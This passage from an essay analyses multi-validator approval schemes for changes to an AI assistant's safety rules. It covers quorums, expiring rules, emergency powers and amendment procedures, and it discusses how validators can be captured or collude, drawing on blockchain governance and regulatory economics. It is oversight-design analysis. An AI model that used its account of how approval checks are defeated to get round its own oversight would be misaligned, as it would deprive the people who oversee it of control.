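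| A smaller group can extend the old rules | Failed talks lock the chips | Some approvers can secretly keep the old rules for themselves |
| Expired chips revert to a restrictive baseline | Expiry cuts off all computing | It is hard to build, and major states would not accept an indefinite halt to advanced research |
| A ratchet lets rules become only more permissive | Later rules impose abusive demands | Nobody can add a restriction when new evidence justifies it |
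| Present rules limit future rules | A majority misuses its power later | Fairness is hard to define precisely enough for a machine |

Requiring unanimity can make the rules more permissive, because the chips permit whatever the rules do not forbid and each new restriction needs the consent of the approver least worried about the risk. If three blocs would accept a 1, 3 and 10 per cent chance of a serious accident, the rules will allow activities with a 10 per cent chance. Unanimity has the opposite effect when a company wants to loosen an assistant's rules, because the most cautious validator can block the change.

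In discussing supermajorities, Aarne and Petrie imagine a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state. They say that a state needs n − k votes to protect itself when k of n parties must approve a change, but it actually needs n − k + 1. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two refusals still leave the three approvals needed to pass the change.

Giving rules an expiry date is probably the most useful of these ideas for an AI company, but it needs careful design. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about three months, and perhaps one month for the first versions, in which people are likely to find bugs. Because chips lock if their rules expire without being replaced, an approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger is greatest if that approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, since only the others' chips would lock. Letting a majority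 extend the old rules removes most of this threat, but it also lets the approvers sign a stricter rule in public while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each approver's signing device number everything it signs, so that it cannot produce two conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to later research.

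In the five-party example, version 42 could lapse after six months unless three validators renewed it. Unlike the expiry date on an unused approval, this limit would apply to rules already in force. If the rules lapsed, the serving system would load a stricter fallback that the validators had signed in advance. Hospitals and laboratories could still use the assistant for most purposes, and the company would have a strong reason to bring fresh test results to the renewal vote. An outdated filter would also be less likely to stay in use just because the validators could not agree on a new one.

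Aarne and Petrie's ratchet allows only loosening because it is meant to protect chip owners from the rule-makers. They think it could suit a system that starts out very restrictive after a major accident and adds exceptions as people learn what is safe. An AI company might be more tempted by a ratchet that allows only tightening, but then it could not correct a restriction that turned out to be a mistake.

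### Approve, reject or escalate

Most approval rules have two outcomes, so a change that three validators reject and one that three validators never got round to reading both fail. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, separate these cases. Like their system with the diversity constraint, this one reviews changes to cloud computing, and each evaluator can approve, reject or abstain. The system then applies three rules:

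1. It *rejects* the change if any evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a limit r.
2. It *approves* the change if there are fewer than r rejections, none of them from an evaluator with a veto, and at least k approvals.
3. Otherwise it *escalates* the change for further review.

With five validators, k = 3 and r = 2, a change with three approvals, one rejection and one abstention would pass. A change with three approvals and two rejections would fail, although it would pass under a plain 3-of-5 rule. A change with two approvals, one rejection and two missing votes would be escalated. The rejection limit, r, therefore gives an objection more force than an absence. If all five validators approve or reject, the company needs four approvals, but if one is absent, three are enough.

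He and Yu also set a higher quorum for riskier changes. Their prototype has seven evaluators in five classes, which check things like written policy, the state of the system and the predicted effects. One of the seven brings in a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the evaluators that check the system's state and the one that brings in a person can also each veto a change. Similar classes would suit the five validators. For example, a change to the pathogen filter, unlike a change to the assistant's politics, might require approval from someone who had tested the model.

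Disputes over an AI company's rules are harder to escalate. He and Yu's system can pass a dispute to a person, but the five validators could not refer one to the company without giving it back control of the rules. They could instead commission a further test and vote again after a fixed period. If that vote also failed to settle the dispute, the existing rules would stay in place.

### Fewer approvals for tightening than for loosening

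One proposal is to require, for example, four approvals to loosen a safety rule but only two to tighten one. The earlier arithmetic supports some difference, but validators may not be able to tell the two kinds of change apart, and tightening may be less harmless than the proposal implies.

Many changes both loosen and tighten the rules. Version 42 might relax the filter for verified laboratories and strengthen it for everybody else. Cardano's *A First Step Towards On-Chain Decentralized Governance*, which sets out how a blockchain's users vote on its settings, addresses a similar problem by dividing the settings into groups with different thresholds. A proposal that affects several groups must meet the highest of their thresholds. By the same principle, any change that loosens the rules, even in part, would need four approvals. This discourages a company from hiding an unpopular relaxation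 in a package of improvements.

Splitting the package into separate changes would make each easier to classify, but the validators would still need to test the whole. The GPT-4o update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal limiting sycophancy. That update is also hard to classify as a loosening or a tightening, because it changed the model's manner more than what the model would do. When the direction is unclear, the higher quorum should apply.

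Validators could partly automate the classification by asking the old and new versions the same questions. If the new version answers any question the old one refused, the change counts as loosening. This prevents the company from choosing the label, but the result depends on which questions the validators ask.

Even a pure restriction can hurt people. It might keep a nurse from learning the lethal dose of a drug, or a laboratory tracking an outbreak from getting help with a dangerous pathogen. A restriction may also serve a private interest. The employee who told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was technically tightening its rules. Under a two-approval rule, that employee would have needed only one accomplice among the validators, or two if the employee was not a validator.

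Mistakes would also build up on the restrictive side. Suppose each validator approves needless restrictions 10 per cent of the time and their removal 80 per cent of the time. About 8 per cent of needless restrictions would get the two approvals required to take effect, and about 26 per cent of attempts to remove them would fail to get the four required. After some years the assistant might have many restrictions that most validators thought pointless.

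A better version of the proposal would let two validators tighten a rule for 30 days, after which the restriction would lapse unless three validators confirmed it. If the validators judged the matter afresh, fewer than one in 100 needless restrictions would survive the second vote. The lapse should not count as a loosening change, which would need four approvals.

### Emergency powers

By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI knew that the updated GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. The company edited the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. If prompt changes had required approval from outside validators, OpenAI would have had to reach enough of them that Sunday night to approve the edit.

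Formal emergency powers are more established in blockchain governance. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and the holders of its tokens govern it by voting. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* describes a procedure for software changes that typically takes at least 42 days, including the recommended preliminary poll. A 12-member *security council* can make any change at once if nine members approve, but only in a true security emergency, such as a critical flaw that threatens the network. It must afterwards publish a report justifying what it did. The token holders can reduce the council's powers or abolish it.

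Emergency actions by the Arbitrum Security Council need approval from nine of its twelve members, so any four can block one. The council can still reach this quorum quickly. Its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council received warning of a software flaw at 12:23 pm on 13 October 2025 and completed the repair by 2:30 pm.

A more controversial use came on 21 April 2026, when the Arbitrum Security Council froze about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, held by the attacker who had robbed the KelpDAO project (Arbitrum Security Council, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). The council briefly replaced a core program with a version that could send instructions in another user's name, used it to move the money out of the attacker's account, and then restored the original program. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's ordinary governance.

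Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the outcome, but several were uneasy about the method. One pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Others wanted published criteria for when the council may act and who may ask it to. Their concern seems justified, because the constitution's example of an emergency is a flaw that endangers the network, and a theft from one project on the network is not obviously the same thing.

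A month later the council used its powers to protect the amendment procedure. A second *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) notice describes a missing check that would have let anyone disable the channel through which constitutional proposals reach Ethereum. The repair took about 66 hours from the first warning. The council had that long because a message exploiting the flaw would have waited in a seven-day queue, during which the council could have stopped it. A built-in delay can therefore make a slower emergency response safe enough.

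He and Yu also provide a "break-glass" policy for emergencies. The quorum may change, but the system still records the justification and limits what the change can affect, and someone reviews the action afterwards. Permission to make an emergency change typically lasts 120 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for a non-emergency destructive change.

Most emergency repairs to an AI assistant can be much more limited than those a security council makes. The safest immediate response is usually to return to a configuration the validators have already approved, or to switch off the tool that is causing harm. The serving system normally rejects old versions to prevent replay, so the validators would have to sign a fallback for this purpose and store it in that system in advance.

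| Who acts | What they may do | How long it lasts | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company or any one validator | Load the signed fallback, or switch off a tool | 72 hours | Written reasons to all validators within a day |
| Any two validators | Keep that restriction in force | 14 more days | Public report and a vote by all five |
| The full quorum for loosening | Relax a rule without the usual notice period | 30 days | Public report and a fresh vote with full test results |

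One person acting alone can only restrict the assistant, and only briefly. This power also needs a limit on repeated use, because five validators taking turns could keep the assistant restricted for 15 days without any two of them agreeing. The third row covers cases in which a restriction is causing urgent harm, such as a filter that refuses questions from hospitals during an outbreak. The company should still need the normal number of approvals to relax the filter, because an attacker would also claim to have an urgent reason. Arbitrum's two-hour repair suggests that validators with deputies on call could reach a full quorum the same day, though they would have very little evidence for judging a change to an AI system.

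### Changing the approval rule itself

Suppose a change that loosens a safety rule needs four approvals out of five, but amending the approval rule needs only three. Three validators who want to relax the pathogen filter can lower the quorum for loosening changes to three, then relax the filter. The real quorum for a loosening change is therefore the smaller of the two numbers.

The three could reach the same end by removing the validators who object, creating new seats for their allies, redefining "loosening", or extending the emergency powers. An amendment quorum that covers only the number k would not prevent any of this. The quorum should apply to every part of the approval rule, including the list of public keys on the serving system, and should be at least as high as the highest quorum for ordinary changes. Somebody must also decide which quorum a given proposal needs. On Arbitrum,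 proposers have to label each proposal as constitutional or not, and the constitution advises token holders to vote against any proposal with the wrong label.

Amendments can also be too difficult. If all five validators had to sign an amendment, one lost key would prevent them from replacing that key. Routine key replacements need their own procedure. A member of Arbitrum's council can replace their own signing key without a vote, but the change has to go through the normal waiting periods, so the other members have time to notice if a thief requested it.

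In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000), the economists Salvador Barbera and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule *self-stable* if no alternative could defeat it in a vote held under that rule. They found that in some groups no rule is self-stable.

The five validators could be such a group. Suppose the safety lead, the trustee and the government institute would each prefer a quorum of two, because they value speed. The evaluator prefers three and the civil-society body four. Each likes a quorum less the further it is from their favourite. If every quorum also governs its own amendment, the following happens:

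- Under 5-of-5, all five prefer a quorum of four, so they adopt it.
- Under 4-of-5, everyone except the civil-society body prefers three. That makes four votes, which is enough.
- Under 3-of-5, the three who favour speed can lower the quorum to two.
- Under 2-of-5, the evaluator and the civil-society body can raise it to three again.

A quorum of one would not last either, since any validator could raise it. The group would therefore keep switching between two and three, even though no one's preferences had changed.

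A separate quorum for amendments stops the cycle. If ordinary changes need three approvals and amendments need four, the three who want a quorum of two are one vote short. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the published version of the paper, Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair of rules, one for ordinary business and one for amendments, and prove that a self-stable one always exists. They call using the same rule for both "dangerously simplistic".

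However, self-stability does not guarantee safety. In this example, a 2-of-5 rule that takes four votes to amend would be just as stable, because only two validators want to raise the approval threshold. The analysis also assumes that the membership is fixed, but people who dislike an approval rule may find it easier to replace the validators than to amend the rule.

Arbitrum's constitution makes it fairly hard to remove council members. Half the council's 12 seats come up for election each year. Before a term ends, a member can be removed only if nine council members vote for it, or if five-sixths of the votes cast by token holders favour it and enough token holders take part. The constitution also recommends that no more than three members be associated with one organisation. Four members could block any decision that needs nine of the twelve votes, so this limit would keep any one organisation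 from having a veto.

A veto can be hard to remove if its holders can also veto its removal. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, has a council whose only power is to cancel a proposal during the two days between a successful vote and its execution. ENS (2026) lists the conditions for cancelling, which include a proposal passed with bought votes and one that violates a specific article of the ENS constitution. Members may not cancel a proposal merely because it is unpopular. But ENS DAO acknowledges that a hijacked council could cancel everything, including the proposal to abolish it. As a remedy, anybody can remove the council's power after two years, unless token holders have voted to extend it.

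An expiry date removes an entrenched validator without a vote, but it gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. In June 2026, a proposal to renew the ENS security council failed in the binding vote after ENS co-founder Nick Johnson voted against it. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked Renewal* (2026) estimates that Johnson controls about half of all delegated votes. Johnson said that he supported renewal but not the proposed members. Token holders then elected a new eight-member council that includes Johnson, and approved it in July, shortly before the old council's term ended. The new council has a quorum of five out of eight instead of four.

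In the five-party example, it might be best for validators to serve fixed, staggered terms, with each seat filled by the kind of body it represents. Removing a validator early could require the other four to agree. Two corrupt validators could then protect each other, but only until the first of their terms ended. The quorum should stay the same while a seat is empty. If it fell with the number of validators, removing one would make the next change easier to pass.

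### Cardano's separate voting bodies

Cardano divides approval power among three bodies. Holders of its currency, ada, can vote through *delegated representatives*, whose votes count in proportion to the ada delegated to them. *Stake pool operators* run the computers that process transactions, and their votes are weighted in a similar way. A *constitutional committee*, in which each member has one vote, decides whether proposals comply with a written constitution. Binding decisions need approval from at least two of the three, and a major software upgrade needs approval from all three.

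Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, explain that the bodies that approve Cardano upgrades contribute different kinds of judgement. For instance, representatives might vote for larger blocks of transactions because they want lower fees, but the operators know whether smaller computers can cope. An upgrade needs 60 per cent of the representatives' votes, 51 per cent of the operators' votes and the committee's approval. On the interim committee, five of the seven members had to approve. Even with all three approvals, an upgrade goes ahead only if enough operators install the software.

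The committee is supposed to consider only whether a proposal is constitutional, though no software enforces this limit. If it exceeds its role, the other two bodies can pass a motion of no confidence. The committee has no vote on the motion or on its replacement. This avoids the problem that ENS faced, but Cardano then cannot approve ordinary changes until the voters have chosen a new committee. After a new committee or constitution takes effect, approval of all other proposals also pauses briefly so that the committee can look at them again. An AI company could adopt a similar pause to prevent anyone from replacing a validator and pushing through a contested change on the same day.

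The separation is less complete for amendments. The representatives and the committee can change the voting thresholds. According to the specification, the operators have no vote on such changes, even to their own threshold. The representatives and the committee could therefore make a motion of no confidence almost impossible to pass by raising the share of operators it requires, unless the guardrails script, an optional program that screens proposals, prevented this.

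The bodies may also overlap. An operator can become a representative, and one large holder of ada can have influence in both groups. Talmon and Elem report that ten representatives held 48.7 per cent of the active voting power in March 2026, enough to block anything that needs 67 per cent. Only about 15.7 per cent of the ada in circulation was taking part, so 67 per cent of the active votes equalled about 10.5 per cent of all ada in circulation. Cardano does not count inactive representatives, because otherwise their silence could eventually stop every proposal, but this also means that controlling the result takes less ada when turnout is low.

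## Capture of validators by the party they check

A validator is *captured* when it comes to serve the party it should be checking. A company that cannot convince its validators that a change is safe may still be able to get the change approved by capturing them. A captured validator keeps its seat and its key, so the computers that run the assistant still accept its signatures. In the five-party example, the company can already tell its own safety lead how to vote, so capturing two of the other four validators would give it the three approvals it needs for any change.

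### What counts as capture

The test for capture is whether evidence could have changed the validator's vote. A captured validator would have found a reason to approve the relaxed pathogen filter even after bad test results that would have led an honest one to refuse. A high approval rate doesn't prove capture, because a careful validator will also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless.

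Several other situations can look much the same from outside, but they call for different protection.

| Situation | What the validator is trying to do | How the bad change gets through | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Check the company | It may not be bad; if it is, the validator made a mistake | Better evidence |
| Capture | Please the company, or profit from it | The validator approves whatever the evidence | Separate appointment and pay, rechecking |
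| Infiltration | Serve an attacker, from the start | The validator approves the attacker's change | Identity checks, two people for each key |
| Coercion | Check the company, but avoid a threat | The validator approves out of fear | Legal protection, secret votes |
| Defeat | Check the company | The validator refuses, and the company overrides or replaces it | Protected seats, refusals that computers enforce |

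Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recounts that OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board was defeated but had clearly not been captured by Altman, since it had used its strongest power against him. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model.

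Paying the directors differently would not have preserved their decision. A validator who refuses to sign a new rule file is in a stronger position, because the serving system keeps the old file without anyone's cooperation. But if the company can then replace the validator, the refusal only delays the change. The successor will know why the seat was vacant, so the replacement can lead to coercion or capture later.

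The XZ Utils affair of 2024 was a case of capture by infiltration. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful fixes. Other accounts, possibly belonging to the same attacker, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gained the power to approve changes and publish releases, and in February 2024 published a version with a hidden back door into servers that used it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed it on 29 March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

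Jia Tan seems to have been hostile from the start rather than captured, and Collin never stopped trying to protect XZ Utils. A civil-society body with few staff could make the same mistake by accepting a capable volunteer's offer to look after its signing device. Paying that body from an independent fund would not expose a hostile volunteer, but requiring two long-standing employees to operate the device might stop one.

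### How a company can win over a validator

A company that chooses its validators may not need to influence their votes, because it can appoint people who already sincerely believe its products are safe. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's founders helped to select the first members of the trust that can appoint most of the company's directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in the article, thought this could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. If the company also controls reappointment, validators nearing the end of their terms have a reason to agree with it.

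Being paid by the party they check can have a similar effect on validators, even if someone else appointed them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. An outside evaluator that gets most of its income from one AI company would face the same temptation to favor that company, even if nobody mentioned future contracts.

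Capture through control of information may be the hardest kind to notice. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes how it can happen without a bribe or threat. A government pays a regulator to report on a firm, but can see only whether a report exists, not how accurate it is. Suppose proper tests of an AI model cost an evaluator $200,000, and the fee for a report is the same. If the company offers its own, less accurate results for free, the evaluator can pass them on and keep the whole fee, while the company benefits from the vaguer report.

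Agrell and Gautier's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered doubled to 115 million while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It relied heavily on standards and estimates from industry. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, industry consultants predicted compliance costs of $1 billion, but the actual cost was $228 million to $278 million. A regulator can accept a wrong figure like this without being corrupt if it lacks the staff to work out a better one.

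A company can also offer a validator's staff their next job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer this to a bribe. Bribes are secret, so a regulator cannot easily tell whether the firm will pay, but when former regulators move into good jobs at the firm, their successors can see that it rewards leniency. But Agrell and Gautier say that studies have found little support for this "revolving door", and that only a small fraction of regulators' staff seek or get jobs in the industry they oversee. The fraction may well be larger in AI, because AI companies employ so many of the people who know how to test a model.

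Finally, a validator may come to share the company's outlook by working with it. Validators who work with the company's engineers every week learn which risks the engineers take seriously and may stop asking about the others. Refusing a change also makes more work for the validator, who has to write reasons, attend meetings and review a second version. Agrell and Gautier mention research that calls this "situational capture", where a regulator who finds more violations has more to do.

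### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

The economic theory of capture usually starts with Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that the regulation mainly benefits the industry. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and official support for higher prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

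Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to road transport. States allowed heavier four-wheeled lorries where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among the 48 states. Texas and Louisiana favoured railways more openly. They allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds of freight if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

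The correlation fits Stigler's theory but doesn't prove it, because states with better roads also had a safety reason to allow heavier lorries. A later reassessment in ProMarket lists "Stigler overclaims" first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and its main example is his sentence about regulation belonging to industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although nearly every discussion of the subject now cites the article.

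The imbalance in attention that Stigler described also applies to validators. He argued that voting on every issue would be far too burdensome for citizens, so they give representatives wide discretion. Few of the people whom a weak pathogen filter endangers will hear of the vote on it, whereas the company will follow every stage. Stigler's theory also implies that capture need not mean looser rules. If the same validators oversaw several companies, the largest might welcome an approval process so expensive that smaller rivals could not afford it.

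### Splitting the evidence between two regulators

Stigler explains why an industry would want to control its regulator but not how to make that harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that a government can make such control harder by dividing tasks and information among several regulators, even if all of them are open to corruption.

In models of this kind, a firm profits from knowing something that the government does not, such as its true costs. If a regulator discovers this, the firm would share its profit in return for the regulator's silence. To prevent this, the government has to reward an honest report at least as well as the firm would reward silence.

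A simplified example shows how splitting the evidence can help. Suppose a relaxed filter may have either or both of two flaws, A and B, and the company knows which. Launching the filter is worth $12 million to the company if the validators report no flaws, $4 million if they report one, and nothing if they report both. Each flaw has its own test, which always finds it if it is present.

1. If one validator runs both tests and finds both flaws, its silence is worth $12 million to the company. Somebody has to offer it a reward of $12 million to make honesty pay as well.
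2. Now the outside evaluator tests only for A and the government institute only for B, and neither knows the other's result. The evaluator finds flaw A.
3. If the institute is about to report B, hiding A is worth $4 million to the company. If there is no flaw B, hiding A is worth $8 million.
4. The evaluator cannot tell which is true. If it demands $8 million, the company may refuse, so the most it can demand and be sure of getting is $4 million.
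5. A reward of $4 million for each flaw is then enough to keep both validators honest, at a total cost of $8 million instead of $12 million.

When one validator is honest, the other can earn less by staying silent, and each has to bargain without knowing how much its silence is worth. This makes a corrupt deal harder to reach for any given reward.

The saving depends on strong assumptions. Laffont and Martimort's result concerns regulators who make the corrupt offer themselves and choose terms the firm will accept whatever its characteristics. In the example, an evaluator who thought flaw B unlikely might gamble on demanding $8 million. The company could also make the offer, and if it knew there was no flaw B, it could beat the reward by offering the evaluator $5 million. This is a serious limitation for AI, where the company decides whom to hire or fund. The company must also be unable to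 arrange both deals together, since it would pay a little over $8 million to hide both flaws and gain $12 million.

The theory also assumes that the two validators do not collude. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, calls this assumption the "major weakness" of the 1999 model and similar ones, because two regulators who colluded perfectly would be no better than one. Withholding information from each regulator makes collusion harder but does not rule it out.

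Separation also means paying for two staffs, neither of which sees the whole problem. A filter might pass the evaluator's test in English and the institute's test for long conversations, yet fail in long conversations in Portuguese. Laffont regards it as an empirical question whether the better incentives outweigh the loss of coordination. For developing countries short of skilled regulators, he tentatively advised starting with centralised regulation and decentralising part of it later. People who can test advanced AI models are also scarce, so five separate testing teams may not be realistic yet.

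Validators can limit the loss of coordination by keeping their results from one another only until each has signed a report. After that, a validator cannot hide a flaw without contradicting its signed report, so all five can safely share what they know before they vote.

Separating the people who approve a change from those who investigate afterwards may be just as useful. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares using a single monitor to inspect a firm both before and after an accident with using a different monitor for each job. A firm can spread its bribes to a single monitor over many occasions, which makes them easier to arrange and conceal. With two monitors, the first has to worry that the second will discover the deal. Canada made a similar separation when it moved accident investigations from its transport department, which also set and enforced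 the safety standards, to an independent board. An AI company could likewise have someone other than the five validators investigate any serious harm that follows a change they approved.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best direct evidence on how auditors are affected by who appoints and pays them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

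The old system already had several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories in the unreformed group paid an average of about $480 for an audit that cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

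The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received about $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

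To measure false reporting, the researchers had the same colleges check a sample of the unreformed factories too. There, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, such as soot, they reported 93 per cent of factories as compliant, while the colleges' repeat readings put 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors placed 73 per cent of their particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range, which suggests that auditors who invented readings chose ones that would pass without attracting attention.

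The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

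Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for factories far above the limit, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report. Part of the measured fall depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the unreformed group, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11.

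Every reformed factory got all the parts of the reform at once, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. But reported pollution jumped at these factories when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought a benefit of $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors.

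### Rechecking a safety judgement

Random assignment and a central pool could work for AI evaluators with few changes. A company would pay into the pool but would not choose its evaluators or set their pay. The main obstacle is the small number of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, but if an AI evaluator were drawn from only three or four, the company would have a fair idea of whose favor to seek. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so it would be sensible to assign them for a few years rather than for a single change. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

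Repeating a validator's work is harder to apply to AI than to pollution testing. A second technician can measure smoke from the same chimney and get roughly the same number, and the law sets the limit. A second evaluator can put the same questions to the same model and check how often it gave dangerous answers. That would catch an evaluator who invented results or never ran the tests, but not one who ran easy tests or who decided from accurate results that 3 dangerous answers in 1,000 were acceptable.

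Paying for agreement with the second evaluator could even do harm, because an evaluator who found a danger that the other had missed would lose money, and both would soon learn to run the same standard tests. Deliberately flawed changes are a better test, because whoever plants the flaw knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes what an inspector is watching and sees whether the inspector reports it. The planted changes have to look genuine, and neither the company nor the validators should know which they are. The serving system should reject them even if all five validators sign.

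The number of checks matters as well. If an evaluator falsifies ten reports and somebody rechecks a random fifth of all reports, the chance of catching at least one is 89 per cent. An AI evaluator might write only four reports a year, and if it falsified all four, the chance would be 59 per cent. With so few reports, it would be better to recheck half, which raises the chance to 94 per cent. The panel could also look for results that cluster just below a risk threshold, as the soot readings did, though a company that trains its models to stay just under the threshold would produce the same pattern without any falsified reports.

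### Terms, appointments and dissents

Fixed terms limit how long a company has to win over each validator. Suppose each of the four validators other than the safety lead has a 5 per cent chance of being captured each year, and a captured validator stays captured. After ten years, the chance that at least two of them are captured is 53 per cent. With four-year terms it never exceeds 16 per cent, provided that each new validator starts out independent. A single non-renewable term also removes the incentive to please whoever decides on renewal. But fixed terms did little in Gujarat's old system, where the factory also chose the next auditor.

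Who appoints validators therefore matters more than how long they serve. The earlier k − 1 limit on keys and test reports also applies to validators, so under a 3-of-5 rule no party should appoint, dismiss or fund more than two of them. The company already has the safety lead, so if it also selects the mission trustee, it should have no say over the other three. Those three should not all depend on a single government department or foundation, because the company would then need to win over only that one body.

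Funding at arm's length works only if the fee covers the cost of the work. A pool that pays too little invites soft capture, because the evaluator will be tempted to rely on the company's ready-made results. The company should also be unable to reduce its contribution after the evaluator refuses to approve a change. A levy fixed in advance for several years, unlike a yearly donation, would prevent this.

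A *cooling-off period* bars validators and their staff from working for the company for some time after they leave. A long ban may deter good candidates, particularly where the companies are the main employers. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban is usually less efficient than making later employment depend on what the regulator reported. One version for AI would bar only validators who had voted to loosen a rule in their last two years in the post. That would give departing validators a reason to refuse good changes, so it might be wiser to try it first on the riskiest class of change.

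Published dissents make capture easier to see. If a civil-society body on a five-member panel explains in writing that a safety filter failed in Portuguese, and the other four members approve it anyway, outsiders can ask them why. Written reasons also let later investigators compare what each validator knew with how it voted. However, public votes let the company check whether a validator it has favoured voted as it wanted. Secret votes make bribery less attractive for that reason, but they also shield validators who never read the file. For a small panel of institutions with public duties, publication seems the better choice.

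### Validators who know too little

Rules that keep validators independent of AI companies can also leave them without the knowledge to judge a change. Someone who has never worked at an AI company, takes no money from one and leaves after four years may not understand what relaxing a safety filter does. A validator without that understanding will refuse good changes out of caution or approve bad ones because the company's explanation sounded convincing.

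The objection is serious, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a validator close to the company wrongly approves 5 per cent of harmful changes when it is honest, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the company has captured it, in which case it approves them all. On average, it approves 14.5 per cent of harmful changes. A distant validator that is never captured but wrongly approves 15 per cent of them is no better.

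A close validator and a distant one are more useful together than two of the same kind. If the same funding captures two close validators, both approve a harmful change about 10 per cent of the time. A close validator and a distant one both approve it only 2 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. Two distant validators would do equally well if their failures were independent, but they would probably rely on the same explanations from the company and so make the same mistakes.

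Validators would also depend less on the company's goodwill for information if the approval rule automatically rejected a change whenever the company withheld test results or kept validators from questioning its engineers. Validators may still place staff inside the company, but those staff could come to share its outlook, so they should rotate and someone who works elsewhere should cast the vote. A validator without money and skilled people will end up relying on the company's figures, as OSHA did with vinyl chloride.

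## Collusion among validators

Separate funding and appointment can stop validators from depending on the company, but not from making deals with one another. *Collusion* is coordination between validators, open or tacit, that defeats the purpose of asking for their approval separately. Unlike capture, which needs only one validator serving the company, collusion takes at least two, and they may be serving only their own interests.

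### Four forms of collusion

In *joint bribery*, an outsider pays enough validators to pass or block a change. The outsider might be the company, a customer who wants a filter removed, or a rival who wants to delay the product.

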